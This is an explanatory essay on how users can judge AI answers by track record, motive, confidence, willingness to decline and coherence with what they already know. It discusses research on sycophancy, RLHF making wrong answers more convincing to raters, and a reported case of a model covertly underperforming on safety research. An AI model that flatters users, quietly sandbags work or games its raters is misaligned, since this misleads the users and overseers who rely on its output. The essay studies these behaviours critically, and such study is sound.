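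Two-thirds of the participants expected contestants to show the strongest evidence available. When the contestant arguing for "long" showed a stick of only 6 inches, or the one arguing for "short" showed one of 4 inches, these participants moved away from the contestant's claim, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The others averaged 50.1. Barnett and colleagues didn't assign people to the two groups, so the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid.

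A weak argument is evidence against a claim only if the speaker wants to persuade and would know of better evidence if it existed. A general chatbot that gives a weak argument for a historical claim may have failed to produce a better one, so the user should not take the weak argument as a sign that the claim is false. If a shop's chatbot has a laptop's full specifications but recommends it only for its colour, the buyer has reason to suspect that its other features are poor.

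### Agreement without a flatterer

Kubsch describes AI as a case in which "the source side has been emptied", leaving mainly the content and a persuasive surface. In Oktar and colleagues' model, the listener cares whether anything besides the truth and the listener's benefit makes an answer more likely. Even though a chatbot earns no commission, that influence could come from its training, the interests of the companies involved, instructions the user can't see, or the model's own goals.

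Unlike a human flatterer, a language model can end up flattering people without planning to or hoping for something in return. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites evidence that the human preferences used in training can favour answers that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

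Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A common training method penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the penalty has a weight of 0.2 and the model started out equally likely to give either answer, training that fully optimised its objective would produce odds of 1.5 to the power of 1/0.2, or 1.5⁵, which is about 7.6 to 1. The model would then agree 88% of the time, although no rater or developer intended it to flatter.

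Approval works like the referral bonus here. When users can see whether an answer is right, as with a program that either runs or crashes, they will mostly approve of right answers, so the user and the AI system both benefit when the answer is right. When users can't tell and have already said what they think, their approval depends more on whether the answer agrees with them. The system's agreement therefore deserves the least weight when a question is hard to check and the user has revealed the answer they hope for.

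A sycophantic system's disagreement is more informative than its agreement. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time, and the system agrees with them 95% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong. The system's agreement raises the chance that the user is right only to 79%, while its disagreement lowers it to 23%.

A system can also be sycophantic without praising anybody or endorsing anything false. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. The rule was that the numbers were even. An ordinary chatbot behaved just like one instructed to confirm the user's guess. Only 5.9% of people who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers instead. Examples chosen to fit a guess can all be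 genuine and still hide that the guess is too narrow. Users can reduce the problem by asking for cases that would prove them wrong, or by not mentioning their guess.

### Whether users notice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

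The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or did not. Those who got the endorsing model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted its ability and integrity more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

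In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI system. Participants rated the supposed AI as less trustworthy, but a sycophantic reply swayed them just as much, so their vigilance about the source didn't protect them from its influence.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar preference in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants chose agreeable chatbots over ones that challenged their beliefs, and became more extreme and more certain after talking to the agreeable ones. They saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. They may have been right about the challenging ones, which disputed whatever the user believed, but the agreeable ones were biased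 too. Cheng and colleagues' experiments also lacked a neutral model, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

In one of Naveed and Fain's studies, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and an ordinary version, included for comparison, had no special instructions. On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.73 and in the ordinary one at 4.26. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

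The sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. In separate tests where agreeing half the time would be neutral, the ordinary version agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time. The instructions changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner rather than its independence.

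Sycophancy can be hard to spot even when it spoils the user's work. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied beginners who used a chatbot to fix faulty machine learning programs. A highly sycophantic chatbot reinforced their misconceptions and made their results worse, but most of them said they hadn't noticed the sycophancy. Some people do notice, such as a ChatGPT user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), who wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." About 1.3% of the discussions in that study mentioned such a loss of trust, though other users may have noticed and not written about it.

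### The companies behind the answer

A chatbot's developer gains when people come back. Cheng and colleagues argue that because users prefer sycophancy, developers have little incentive to reduce it. Developers also gain from accuracy, but mainly where customers can measure it. A software company will soon find out if a model's code fails, but someone who asks whether they treated their sister fairly may never learn that the answer was poor.

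The company that offers a chatbot, called the deployer, is often not the one that trained the model. A bank, for example, may build its assistant on another company's model. The bank and its customer both want the customer to reset a password correctly, but only the bank is sure to gain if the customer moves their savings there. The customer can ask who gains if they act on a particular answer, as one might with Joan when she is selling a print.

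An AI system's answers can reflect the interests of the people behind the material it reads. Someone who asks for a vitamin supplement recommendation may get an answer based on pages that a manufacturer paid for, and depends on the system to discount them. Wu and colleagues tested whether language models do this. In short scenarios like the credit card one, the judgements of models that answered without extended reasoning correlated with people's at more than 0.9. For 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, the models' judgements correlated with the rational model's predictions at less than 0.2. Prompting them to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives helped considerably. AI models have improved since then, but a user can still ask where a recommendation comes from and who paid for it.

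### Instructions the user can't see

Deployers usually give a model written instructions, called a system prompt, which it receives before the user's first message. Users of a chatbot may not know that these instructions exist, whereas customers in a shop know that its sales staff have been given instructions and can often guess what they are.

Naveed and Fain's four versions differed only in these instructions. On ordinary general knowledge questions, all four got between 53% and 54% right. On a different set of questions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version still had the right answer at the end for 81.9% of these questions, the ordinary version for 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one for 8.7%. These figures come from one small model, and other models may resist pressure better.

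A user who tested the four versions with neutral questions would have found them equally good. Anyone keeping a record of a system's errors should therefore sometimes argue for a wrong answer, to see whether the system gives way.

### Goals of the model itself

It is harder to tell whether a model has goals of its own. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The drop in quality was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI could not identify the exact cause. A tendency to please doesn't easily explain the drop, because the people who set the tasks wanted them done well. Lack of ability doesn't explain it either, because the model did better on comparable tasks with a different purpose.

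Whether or not this counts as a motive, the quality of the work depended on something other than the model's ability, and the model didn't disclose it. Someone relying on the work who was sure that machines have no motives would have blamed the poor results on hard tasks. If the model had openly refused, they would at least have known to look for help elsewhere.

The finding concerns one model and one kind of work, so it gives users little reason to suspect sabotage when they ask for a recipe, but it is a reason not to rule out motives altogether. If a usually capable system does oddly poor work on a sensitive task, users can give it an equally difficult task with a different purpose and compare the results.

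### What a speaker has at stake

People also trust speakers because speakers have something to lose. According to Sperber and colleagues, someone who asserts something commits to giving genuine information and expects to be believed partly because of that commitment. Misleading a person they deal with regularly may benefit them immediately but damage their reputation later. How much this risk restrains them depends on how much they care about the future, so some people may adopt a policy of being trustworthy and others may not.

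Suppose an accountant can save work worth 100 by guessing the answer to a client's question. If the client is worth 5,000 over the years, and there is a 10% chance that they find out and leave, guessing loses the accountant 500 on average, so it is better to look the answer up. The accountant has this reason to be careful with each answer because they both choose what to say and would lose the client.

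Nobody at an AI company chooses the words of a particular answer. Suppose 10% of users notice a certain kind of error, 1% of those leave, and each user who leaves was worth 500 to the company. One such error then costs the company 0.5 on average, which is less than paying a person to check the answer. Ten million of them cost 5 million, which may well justify better training. Reputation therefore gives developers a reason to reduce common, visible errors, but does little about errors that are rare or that users don't notice. It can also encourage sycophancy, because users trust a sycophantic system more and return to it.

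Outside testers can find problems that users miss if they use the right test. A general knowledge test would have shown no difference between Naveed and Fain's four versions. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require sycophancy tests before a model is released. Such tests would help users estimate how often a system is sycophantic, but a deployer can change the system prompt afterwards. Even an accurate error rate doesn't show which answers are wrong.

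A company can be legally liable for a single answer its AI system gives. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. But the passenger had to discover the error and show what it had cost him. Someone who never apologises to a friend, because a chatbot said they had done nothing wrong, would find it hard to prove a loss. Cheng and colleagues describe sycophancy as a currently unregulated category of harm.

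Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with". Deployers may ask Claude to keep its system prompt confidential, but Claude should not claim to have none. Anthropic also accepts that people rely on sources they can't check, such as a doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as the source is reliable and they would trust it less if it weren't. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the model to help users and "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". They also ask the model to express uncertainty when that would affect what the user does, which helps users trust each answer only as much as it deserves.

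Such rules commit a company publicly, somewhat as an assertion commits a speaker, and critics can point to them when a model falls short. But they describe the developer's aims, which training may not achieve. In a 2026 test, Naveed and Fain asked an OpenAI model, without special instructions, for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems. Among the comparisons that showed a difference, the feedback became more positive in 94.7% when the user said they really liked the piece, and in 79.5% when the user said they had written it. A poet may get a franker opinion by asking for one without saying whose poem it is.

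## Reading fluency, confidence and willingness to answer

A user with no record of a system's errors and no idea who gains from its answers can still judge an answer by how it sounds. People often judge each other this way. A mechanic who can explain why a car won't start promptly, clearly and without hedging seems to know about cars, and usually does.

### Why a confident person is worth listening to

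To speak fluently about a complicated subject, a person has to recall the facts, put them in order and find the technical terms while talking, which is hard for somebody who hasn't thought about the subject before. People also tend to judge a statement more likely to be true when it is easy to read or hear. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) cites experiments in which this ease influenced even people who knew enough to reject the statement, and others in which a warning didn't remove the effect.

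Sounding confident takes little effort, since anyone can say "definitely". Confidence is informative mainly because listeners punish people who are confident and wrong. In Tenney and colleagues' (2007) experiments on court testimony, an error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail than when the witness had been unsure of it. After the error, the unsure witness could seem more credible. People normally find confident witnesses more credible, and Kubsch takes the study to show that this continues until something exposes the confidence as unwarranted.

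Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, tested the idea that a confident speaker is making a kind of promise. Participants received the same advice from a confident adviser and an unconfident one, and were more likely to follow the confident one. Once they learned that the advice was bad, they trusted the confident adviser less than the unconfident one.

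Such a penalty can keep confidence informative. Suppose a confident claim gains the speaker 2 units of trust if it is right and loses 8 if it is wrong, while a hedged claim gains 1 or loses 1. If the speaker is right with probability q, confidence gains 10q − 8 on average and hedging gains 2q − 1. Confidence is the better choice only when q is above 87.5%, so a listener who hears "definitely" from a speaker who cares about trust can infer that the speaker is at least that sure. If a wrong confident claim lost only 1 unit, confidence would always be the better choice and the listener could infer nothing from it.

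A consultant who moves to a new client every month avoids most of the penalty for being wrong, and so can sound sure of everything at little risk. Even among people, then, confidence is better evidence that a claim is right when the speaker will still be around when the facts come out.

### Real features that carry less information

Maynard argues that a chatbot's fluency, warmth and apparent lack of self-interest are "honest non-signals", meaning that the system really has these traits but they don't indicate organised knowledge, goodwill and impartiality as they would in a person. A model writes just as smoothly about a subject on which its training data were sparse or contradictory as about one they covered well. A good doctor will say when a question is outside their specialty, and Maynard thinks that language models have no built-in equivalent. His claim about self-interest is the weakest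 of the three, because training for approval and a deployer's hidden instructions can both bias an answer.

People ignore many empty signals, such as an advertisement that calls a product "the best". Maynard gives three reasons why they may not do the same with a chatbot. They know that anybody can write "the best", whereas a well-organised page on kidney disease looks as if it took work. Unlike an advertiser, who obviously wants to sell something, a chatbot usually doesn't seem to want anything. A chatbot responds to the details of the user's situation, which a person could do only by paying attention.

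Kubsch reaches a similar conclusion but puts more weight on accountability. He argues that training makes a model sound confident, but the model has no reputation at risk as a human speaker does. In his view, people's vigilance still works but the cues it relies on do not: "the machinery is intact and its cue ecology is broken". This is his reply to Mercier, whose evidence that people are hard to fool comes from communication between humans.

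Kubsch also thinks that, because an AI's answer has no human speaker, readers imagine an expert from its tone and jargon and judge the answer by how much they trust that expert. A reader who thinks of science as technical and settled will imagine an authority and accept the answer, while one whose community has been harmed by science may imagine someone they distrust and reject a correct answer on equally poor grounds.

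Both arguments need a qualification, because a cue is informative whenever it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones, whatever the reason. A thermometer makes no effort and has no reputation, but its reading is good evidence of the temperature because its makers built it so that the reading follows the temperature. Effort and reputation help keep people's cues informative, and training might do the same for a model's. Maynard and Kubsch are right that users can't assume that a chatbot's confidence means what a colleague's does, but it may still be informative, and someone has to measure whether it is.

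### How much evidence there is for the argument

Maynard presents his argument as a hypothesis and says nobody has tested it directly. The most striking finding he cites is that AI-written messages changed attitudes more than human-written ones in a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which used 19 language models and had nearly 77,000 participants. He notes that the study measured short-term changes on specific topics. The AI-written messages may also have contained better arguments, in which case people were right to change their minds.

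An experiment on warmth comes closer to testing this. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel, 2026), 462 working adults made six judgements comparing populations. Each time, an AI recommended the option the participant hadn't chosen, so it was wrong whenever the participant had been right. Some participants got a plain recommendation, while others got the same recommendation in a message that acknowledged their point of view, called their first answer understandable and related the advice to it.

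The warmer message raised the odds that people would drop a right answer for a wrong one by about 50%, and a wrong answer for a right one by 80%. If 30% of each group would have switched after the plain message, about 39% of those with a right answer and 44% of those with a wrong one would switch after the warmer message. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Participants were more willing to follow the advice, but there was no clear sign that they had become better at choosing when to follow it.

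This supports Maynard's claim that warmth can lead people to trust a machine more than its accuracy justifies. But the warmer message was also somewhat more elaborate, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of warmth. It had no human adviser for comparison either. A warm person who knows nothing about populations may sway people just as easily, in which case the weakness would have little to do with AI.

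Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be at greater risk of being misled by AI, because they use it more and may be too sure that they would notice. An expert programmer might catch every invented function name but miss how the model has framed the problem. Clever people may also be better at finding reasons for a belief that the AI has given them. For this last point he cites Kahan and colleagues, who found that people who were better with numbers were more politically divided, because they used their skill selectively to defend their own side.

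Each of these points has a plausible reply. People who use AI more also see more of its mistakes. Kahan's participants were defending beliefs they already held, which is different from adopting new ones from a machine. Maynard himself lists subject expertise among the things that probably protect people. In the population experiment, participants with greater AI literacy reported suspending critical judgement less and verifying more, although these were correlations among questionnaire answers. The speculation is worth testing, but experts don't yet have good reason to think they are worse off than beginners.

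### The gap between a model's confidence and the reader's

A language model has something like a degree of confidence, even when its prose doesn't show it. When it answers a multiple-choice question, for instance, it assigns a probability to each option. Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), compared this confidence with how confident people were in the model's answer after reading its explanation.

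Two measures compare the readers' confidence with the model's. Calibration error is the difference between confidence and accuracy. If people give each answer in a set an 80% chance of being right and only 60% are right, the error is 20 percentage points. The "calibration gap" is how much larger this error is for the readers than for the model. Discrimination is measured here as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The "discrimination gap" is how far the readers' score falls below the model's.

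With the models' ordinary explanations, readers generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, and both gaps were present. The model's internal confidence therefore contained information about its errors that was missing from its explanations. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Length is a weaker sign of substance in a model's writing than in a person's, because a model can produce extra paragraphs about anything on request.

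In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how certain the explanations sounded. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps were narrower than with the ordinary explanations, for all three models. Readers can evidently use expressions of doubt when these reflect the model's confidence. But the researchers selected the matching cases afterwards, so they didn't test how people would treat such a system after weeks of use. The models are also several generations old. And matched wording is only as good as the internal confidence behind it, so if a model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, its explanation will still sound certain.

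An AI system's hedges help users decide what to check if it hedges wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets 10 wrong, and expresses doubt about 6 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. Of the 15 hedged answers, 40% are wrong, compared with fewer than 5% of the other 85. A user with time to check only 15 answers can choose those 15. If the system expressed the same doubt about all 100 answers, its hedges would help no more than a general notice that chatbots make mistakes.

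The same reasoning applies to Kubsch's suggestion that an experienced reader can learn to treat unvarying confidence as a reason for suspicion. If a system always sounds sure, the reader has good reason to ignore its confidence. But the system may still be right 99% of the time, and its tone doesn't show which 1% of its answers are wrong.

### What it means to get an answer at all

The plainest way to express doubt is to say "I don't know". When a person answers a question, that is some evidence that they know the answer, because most people asked for the melting point of an obscure alloy would decline. The more often a language model guesses, the weaker this evidence is.

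Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of this by the company Artificial Analysis. The questions cover subjects such as law, health and software, and are hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The models can't search the web or use other tools. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another model then sorts each response into one of four categories. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in millions of British thermal units per ton:

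- "24.8" is correct.
- "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough.
- "28.0" is incorrect.
- "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted.

The company's "hallucination rate", which could also be called a guessing rate, is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The rate is the share of the questions the model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer when it could have declined. A rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. The test also treats a hedged wrong answer like a confident one, so it measures willingness to answer, not how confident the answers sound.

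In autumn 2026 the rates of leading models differed widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a revised set of questions, gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at their highest effort setting.

Two models could each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly but differ in how often they give wrong answers to the other 50. At a rate of 4%, the first would give 2 wrong answers, and at 59%, the second would give about 30. Leaving partial answers aside, an answer from the first model would have a 4% chance of being wrong (2 in 52) and an answer from the second about a 37% chance (30 in 80), even if the two answers were worded identically.

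The chance of error depends on how much the model knows as well as on the rate, as the table shows for four real models. The company also publishes a net score, which is right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, and the figures for the two 2026 models are partly calculated from it.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Guessing rate | Wrong, per 100 questions | Share of answers that were wrong |
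|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 26% | 22 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68 | 69% | 22 | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59 | 11% | 5 | 7% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed much less readily than GPT-5, but a similar share of its answers were wrong because it got far fewer questions right. Among the 2026 models, Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Carbon, but its answers were over three times as likely to be wrong. Someone who will check every answer anyway might prefer Fable 5.1 for its 68 right answers, while someone who can't check would do better with Carbon, though they would have to look elsewhere when it declined to answer.

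These results also count against a stronger version of the argument about missing signals. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) write in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models have "forced confidence" where people can monitor their own knowledge, and that nothing inside a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. If that were so, Carbon could only decline at random. Since about 93% of the answers it gave were right, it would then have got about 93% right if it had answered every question. The most accurate model on the same results page managed 68%. Carbon must therefore have declined mostly on questions it would have got wrong, which requires some internal difference between those questions and the ones it would have got right. Maynard's remark that models have no built-in way to signal their limits is also too sweeping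 for a model with a rate of 4%.

Everyday questions are much easier than the ones in this test. If a model can answer 98 of 100 such questions, a guessing rate of 59% makes about 1.2% of its answers wrong, and a rate of 4% makes less than 0.1% wrong. That difference still matters to a user whose checking threshold is 1%. But the calculation assumes that the model guesses as readily on easy questions as on hard ones, and that it hasn't been told to decline when unsure. Chatbots can also often search the web, and whether they answer then depends partly on what they find.

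Other figures called "hallucination rates" can measure something else. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model. A rate will look far lower if it counts errors among all answers or is based on easier questions, so a user comparing two models needs figures from the same test.

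### Learning new cues

People learned to be suspicious of advertising over the twentieth century, and Maynard accepts that they might also learn to read AI systems, if there are patterns to learn. The test results suggest that there are some, since an answer from a model that often declines to answer is better evidence than one from a model that rarely declines.

Such lessons may not last as long as they did with advertising, where shoppers could apply the same suspicion for decades. People who rely on a chatbot may have to relearn how it behaves with every release. Artificial Analysis found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, so an answer to a hard question became a better sign that the model knew the answer. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, but Artificial Analysis had changed the questions in between, which may explain some of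 the rise.

Users can measure this by asking questions from their own field that are hard enough for the model to miss some. Among the questions it fails to answer correctly, they can count how often it gave a wrong answer and how often it said it didn't know. If it gave a wrong answer to 18 out of 20 such questions, its willingness to answer is very weak evidence that an answer is correct. They can also test its hedges by comparing how often its doubtful and confident answers are wrong. If the two error rates are about the same, users can ignore the hedges.

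## Checking an answer against what one already knows

A user can judge how far to trust a whole class of answers from a track record, a motive or a hedge, but usually has to check their content to find out which ones are wrong.

Kubsch cites research by Stadtler and Bromme showing that readers who can't judge a claim for themselves normally turn to its source. He also cites work by Braasch and Bråten in which readers paid more attention to who had made a claim when it clashed with their beliefs. When the source is a chatbot, readers often learn little from it. Its answer draws on more texts than it can name, so nobody can trace a claim to the person who first made it. Some systems add citations, but an invented reference looks just like a real one. Kubsch concludes that readers have to judge the content instead. He overstates this slightly, because a system's record of errors is also information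 about the source.

### Why the check is cheap and narrow

According to Sperber and colleagues, the coherence check takes little effort but is limited, because it uses only the beliefs that come to mind while someone works out what a remark means. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that the local pharmacy closes at six. While working out whether they can get there after work, they may remember collecting a prescription at seven last week and notice the contradiction without looking for one.

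The same person may know that tomorrow is a public holiday, when the pharmacy closes at noon. But nothing in the answer brings holidays to mind, so rereading it more carefully may not help.

According to Kubsch, a claim given this quick check can fit the beliefs it brings to mind, contradict them, or connect with none of them.

### Three explanations of a bouncing ball

In Kubsch's example, a student asks an AI system why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. He imagines three answers.

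| Answer | Result of the quick check | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The ball squashes against the floor, which turns some of its energy of motion into heat and sound. | It fits. Energy is conserved, and the answer explains where it went. | Accept it |
| Every bounce just uses up a bit of the ball's energy. | It contradicts the conservation of energy. | Reject it |
| Gravity does negative work on the rising ball, so by the work-energy theorem some kinetic energy dissipates. | No clear result, because the question brought only everyday ideas about energy to mind. | Think further |

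Most of the third answer is true. The total work that forces do on an object equals the change in its kinetic energy, its energy of motion (the work-energy theorem). Gravity slows a rising ball, so gravity does negative work on it. The mistake is the word "dissipates". The ball's kinetic energy turns into potential energy as it rises, and gravity turns all of that back into kinetic energy as the ball falls.

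Suppose a 100-gram ball falls from 1 metre and bounces to 80 centimetres. It gains 0.98 joules of kinetic energy from gravity on the way down, loses 0.78 on the way up and regains 0.78 on the next fall. Ignoring air resistance, it lands as fast as it last left the floor, so it must have lost the missing 0.2 joules while touching the floor.

A student could catch the mistake without this calculation by remembering that a ball thrown straight up comes back to the hand about as fast as it left. If gravity used up energy on every rise, the ball would come back slower. The student has to know something that the wrong answer contradicts, and has to think of it, but doesn't need to know the right answer.

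A student without that knowledge won't find a contradiction, however hard they think. Kubsch is more concerned about students who notice that the answer doesn't quite fit and then accept it because the terminology is impressive. Sperber and colleagues describe something similar among followers of religious leaders and gurus. When a leader makes a claim that followers would reject if they took it literally, they often assume it has a deeper meaning and accept an idea they only half understand. A claim with no definite meaning can't contradict anything, so a reader who can't put an answer in their own words hasn't checked it.

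Kubsch offers the three answers as an illustration and didn't test how students respond to them. The second answer is also less clearly wrong than he suggests. Someone who takes "uses up" to mean that the energy can no longer lift the ball would accept it, and would be roughly right. The result of the check therefore depends on how the reader interprets the claim.

### Errors that fit a misconception

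This check relies on the reader's beliefs, which may be false. A student who thinks that motion uses up energy as a car uses up fuel will accept the second answer, and may object to a correct statement that total energy never changes. A model may have learned the same misconception from human writing, and a sycophantic model may repeat one that the user has revealed, so the check can be weakest on the claims the model is most likely to get wrong.

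People can't list their own misconceptions, but some admit more readily than others that they might have some. Rządeczka and colleagues found that students with more of this intellectual humility about health gave lower credibility ratings to pseudoscience but not to accurate information. The 99 students, aged 18 to 29 and all from one Polish university, rated themselves on nine statements, such as "I don't know everything about health", before reading one of the three conversations.

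GPT-4 wrote all three conversations in the same format and at the same length. The accurate one described known effects of exercise on the brain and on stress hormones. A moderately pseudoscientific one included claims that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. The most extreme one included the claim that electromagnetic fields from contracting muscles realign neural pathways. Students rated the conversations' credibility at an average of 5.30, 3.73 and 3.36 out of 7, respectively. Because the style was the same, the students must have been responding largely to the content.

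Afterwards, 61.6% of the students correctly guessed that an AI system was involved. They had given an average credibility rating of 4.11, almost the same as the 4.18 from students who thought both speakers were human. Rządeczka and colleagues infer that labelling text as AI-generated shouldn't be the main safeguard against misinformation. But no student saw such a label, so the study didn't test whether one would help. The researchers also suggest that people can't tell moderate pseudoscience from the extreme kind, because the difference between 3.73 and 3.36 was not statistically significant. But with so few students, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

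The evidence about humility is also limited. Students rated their own humility, and over 70% gave themselves the highest score on two statements about being open to new information. Yet about 60% said they preferred health sources that confirmed what they already believed. An analysis that combined the two pseudoscientific conversations found that humility mattered more in these than in the accurate one (p = 0.002), but the researchers call this suggestive rather than conclusive. They also didn't measure how much the students knew about health. People who know more may be more aware of what they don't know and better at recognising nonsense, so the study can't show that teaching humility would improve checking.

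### Errors that get past human raters

The people who rate a model's answers for its training use the same quick check as other readers, so training on their ratings tends to remove the errors that readers would notice. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which readers would notice 70, and training removes 60 of those 70 and 5 of the other 30. The model now makes only 35 errors, but readers would notice only 10 of them, or 29% instead of 70%.

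*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training can also make wrong answers more convincing. The training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and an automatic stand-in for the raters often gives the scores. The researchers trained models that are small by today's standards on two tasks. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program.

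For each task, they then asked people to judge the models' answers to 250 questions, from before and after the training. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per answer and could run their own tests. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but afterwards people approved many more of the wrong answers.

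| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Arguments like those that earlier judges had found convincing | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages | Answers like those that chatbot users prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Their faulty programs also became harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, and sometimes passed every test that the evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program than before (558 seconds, up from 540), so they hadn't become lazier.

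A reader's approval is then weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong and a reader approves 80% of the right ones. If they also approve 46.7% of the wrong ones, about 13% of the answers they approve are wrong. If they approve 70.2% of the wrong ones, that figure rises to 18%, only slightly better than the 20% they would get by approving every answer.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, later examined the code and found serious problems. During training on the passages, the software cut them so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic judge that scored the answers did not have access to the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it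 was right.

When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They re-ran only the set-up based on chatbot users' preferences, one of three, and didn't repeat the human study. They also found shortened inputs in the programming task, but said in the forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. Wen's team stood by their claim, replying in the same post that shortened inputs are common in practice and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either.

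People in the human study did miss more errors after the training, but the critique casts doubt on whether normal training has this effect. Both teams' results fit a narrower explanation, that training favours plausible errors when whoever scores the answers lacks the information to tell whether they are right. Wen and colleagues found that a model scored on actual correctness during training misled people far less often when it was wrong. An answer that merely seems right therefore deserves less trust if raters could hardly have checked answers of that kind, such as summaries of reports too long for them to read.

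### True answers that contradict a settled belief

The coherence check can also make people reject something true. The discrete Fourier transform breaks a series of measurements, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. Phones and MRI scanners compute it with the fast Fourier transform, a method published in 1965 that takes about n log n operations for n measurements. Cook (2026) explains in *Faster Fourier Transform* that this seemed to be the best anybody could do. He was writing in October, just after OpenAI had improved on it very slightly. Someone who checked a report of that improvement against the earlier belief might have rejected it.

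On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a much larger improvement, which Maier (2026) describes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. The result concerns circuits whose gates each multiply two earlier values by constants and add the products. In this standard model, the transform needs at least about n times the square root of log n gates, and barely more than that are enough.

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot whether anything can beat n log n, and it correctly says yes. The answer contradicts what the programmer learned, and most claims that contradict a textbook are wrong. If 1 in 50 of them is right, someone who rejects them all will be right 49 times out of 50, but will also reject the one correct claim that should have changed their mind.

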